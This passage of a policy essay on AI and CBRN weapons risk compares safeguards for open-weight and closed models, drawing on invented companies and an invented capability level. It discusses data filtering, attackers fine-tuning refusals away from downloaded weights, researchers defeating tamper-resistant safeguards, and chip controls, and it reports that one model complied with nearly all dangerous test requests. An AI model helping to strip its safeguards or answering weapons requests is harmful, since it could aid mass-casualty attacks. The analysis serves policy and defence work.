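Lawmakers could cover biological models with a separate, lower threshold and a test designed for them, since questions written for chatbots would not work. They should take care not to overburden developers, because universities build many of these models and do not have $3 million to spend on safeguards. Screening DNA orders might reduce the risk more than any rule on models, because a design on a computer does no harm until someone makes it.

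### Why most safeguards do not survive the release of weights

Birch can also avoid a filter by publishing its weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter and train away its refusals, and Birch can't ban an attacker who has no account. Birch also can't correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. A stop order would take the official copy off the internet but wouldn't remove those copies.

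An error does more harm when the developer has published the model's weights. In the safety-case example, Birch's unprotected model added 0.2 successful attacks a year. If Birch kept the weights private and a regulator made it add a filter after one year, the model would add about 0.2 attacks in total. If Birch published the weights and attackers kept using the model, it would add about one attack over five years, and no regulator could reduce that number.

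Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data can provide a safeguard that survives release, because users cannot unlock knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text (a token is a word or part of one). That was more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the conversation, so filtering would do less to stop someone who had already found the right documents.

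Anthropic tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2025, with a more modest result. Filtering reduced a model's score on questions about CBRN weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would have scored 25%. This cut the model's accuracy above chance by about a third without noticeably harming its other abilities.

Both experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. A larger model might use the ordinary biology left in its training data to work out much of what the filter removed. Safeguards added after training have a worse record. Researchers have repeatedly defeated methods meant to make refusals permanent, often by slightly changing the attacks that the methods' inventors had tried. Data filtering is therefore the most promising safeguard for open models, but nobody has shown that it would work for a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2.

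### Whether an equal standard would ban open models

Suppose the law requires that at most 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests get through, as at the invented Level 3. Testers should judge a product in the form attackers can use, which means testing a model behind a company's filter with the filter on, and an open model after someone has tried to train its refusals away. Almost any open model with enough knowledge to reach Level 3 would fail, so holding those models to the same standard would come close to banning them.

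A rule that took effect at Level 3 would not cover most open models, because they would never reach that level. A developer could also keep a model below Level 3 by filtering its training data, and then lawfully publish the weights. OpenAI followed roughly this reasoning in August 2025 when it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open language models in years. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and found that even this version fell short of its High threshold.

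Defenders of open models have good reasons to resist even a partial ban. Researchers can study an open model in ways a company would never allow through its website, hospitals can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, and small firms can build on it cheaply. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have since put their precautions into effect, so the agency might weigh the evidence differently now.

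The better objection is that a ban may come too late. If an equally capable open model is already available, stopping Alder from publishing its own protects nobody. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the overall capabilities of an OpenAI model from six months earlier, when OpenAI was already applying its High biological safeguards to its leading models. GLM-5.2 may be weaker in biology than its overall capabilities suggest. If it is not, the safeguards on a closed model keep attackers from getting that level of help for only about six months, until someone publishes an equivalent open model.

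Six months could still be valuable, especially if governments use the time. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to making society harder to attack "wherever the capability originates", through measures such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, which it warns take years to build. A rule could also require developers to delay publishing a model's weights until the model had been on sale with filters for some time. If attackers found serious new uses for it, the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

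Current policy favors open models over an equal standard for all developers. The White House's testing framework exempts lower-cost open models. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk and a public report. But the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day, even if the report was alarming. The EU is stricter because its exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

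### What China, South Korea and the United Kingdom require

China regulates chatbots heavily, though mostly for reasons unrelated to weapons. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard deals mainly with political content, discrimination and privacy. Under the standard, developers should pay attention to the risk that models could help make biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test for that risk.

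Chinese guidance goes further on CBRN risk. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, told developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. This is the right advice for a country whose best models are open, because data filtering is the safeguard most likely to survive release. The second version, a year later, again listed loss of control over such knowledge as a risk. But neither version is binding, and DeepSeek's newer model complied with nearly all the dangerous requests that Struppek and colleagues sent it. Compliance doesn't prove that the answers were accurate, so DeepSeek may have filtered more training data than the model's refusals suggest.

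South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling incidents. The act does not single out CBRN weapons. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives officials a local contact.

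The United Kingdom has some of the best testers of frontier models but almost no compulsory rules for them to enforce. Its AI Security Institute tests the models for chemical and biological risks by agreement with the companies. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but published no bill that year or the next. A 1974 law makes it a serious crime to make a biological weapon, but does not specify safeguards for AI developers.

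### Ways to reach a developer abroad

Suppose Dogwood, a company outside the United States, publishes a model that is as capable as Birch's but has no safeguards. The American government has four main tools against it.

| Tool | Effect on Dogwood's sales | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access rule | Loses American customers unless it complies | Can still download the model |
| Procurement ban | Loses government customers | None |
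| Chip controls | Later or weaker models to sell | Waits longer for a dangerous model |
| International agreement | None, if every country requires safeguards | Finds no unprotected model, if every country complies |

A market-access rule does the most to protect careful developers from unfair competition. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer with American customers. Large developers that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, which would be difficult to collect from a company with no American assets. However, many businesses use foreign open models through American cloud companies, which do have assets and would obey. CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 put duties on companies that supply computing as well as on developers. A similar duty could stop cloud companies from offering Dogwood's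 model without a filter, which would put it on equal terms with Alder's.

Procurement bans are easier to adopt but achieve less. Several American states barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly over data security. A ban protects careful developers from the banned company's competition for only one customer, the government. It could help with CBRN safeguards only if officials tied it to them, for instance by buying only from companies whose filters had passed a government test. That requirement should apply to American companies too.

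Chip controls are meant to limit what AI developers can build, but they don't require developers to add safeguards. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed its policy several times. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

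Better algorithms undermine chip controls as well as computing thresholds. If the sixfold rate holds, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would need about eight years for the first training run but only 81 days for the second. A modest data centre could then train a model that needs a very large and conspicuous one today. Controls can delay Dogwood's first dangerous model but are unlikely to prevent it. Governments could use the time to agree on safeguards, or even offer easier chip licences to foreign developers that adopt them.

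### International agreement

An agreement among governments is the only one of these tools that could give every developer the same duty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, has banned biological weapons since 1975 but does not provide for inspections. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention would be a suitable place for a rule on AI models, but its members have failed for decades to agree on inspections.

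Voluntary commitments have reached developers in other countries more easily than binding rules have. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Two years later, its framework was still below the standard of its American rivals', and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a D-.

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered how states use AI in their own arsenals, not what a chatbot may tell the public. It does show that the two governments can agree on a narrow point when a disaster would hurt both. A pandemic started with help from either country's chatbots could kill people in both countries.

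Each side would want to check that the other complied. Many proposals for AI treaties rely on counting chips and computing power, and backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is "really bad news" for them. One such proposal, Plan A, would force developers to publish their advances in training algorithms. Plan A treats this as safe because inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to use those advances. If strong models need less computing power than Plan A assumes, a country could hide a project more easily. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows.

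An agreement limited to CBRN safeguards would be easier to check, because inspectors could test the products instead of counting chips. China's leading developers publish many of their models, so American officials can already test those without China's permission. Chinese officials could test American products as customers do, by sending requests through the filter. Neither side would have to reveal its weights or training methods. This kind of inspection would miss a secret model, but the terrorists that CBRN safeguards are meant to stop couldn't use such a model unless someone stole it.

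### Whether domestic rules would hand the lead to China

Opponents of regulation often argue that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. They can point to the American lead, which is only about six months, so a 90-day licence review would use up half of it. Chinese developers also release their model weights for free, so an American business that thinks Claude is released too late or refuses too readily can switch without paying for a licence. A rule that kept American companies from publishing capable open models would make Chinese developers the main source of them, and other countries might then build on the Chinese models.

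The evidence that safeguards don't put developers at a serious disadvantage to unregulated rivals is mostly about cost. Filters now add about 1% to Anthropic's computing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have run their stronger biological safeguards since 2025 without losing the lead, though both might have been further ahead without the safeguards. But they spend so much on training and serving models that a few million dollars for a filter can hardly determine which company leads. Our World in Data finds that the seven models with the highest computing estimates all come from American companies, a lead that has more to do with money and chips than with the absence of rules. Chinese developers are regulated too, and must register their models before offering them to the public.

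Some CBRN safeguards would protect the American lead. Security that stops terrorists from stealing model weights also makes theft harder for rival companies, and strong enough security would stop a state. Checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious accounts can also expose distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic wants developers to monitor for distillation and report it to the government and each other. A developer that dropped these protections to move faster could help its competitors catch up.

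So the objection has force against slow licences and broad bans on open weights, and little against a requirement to run a filter.
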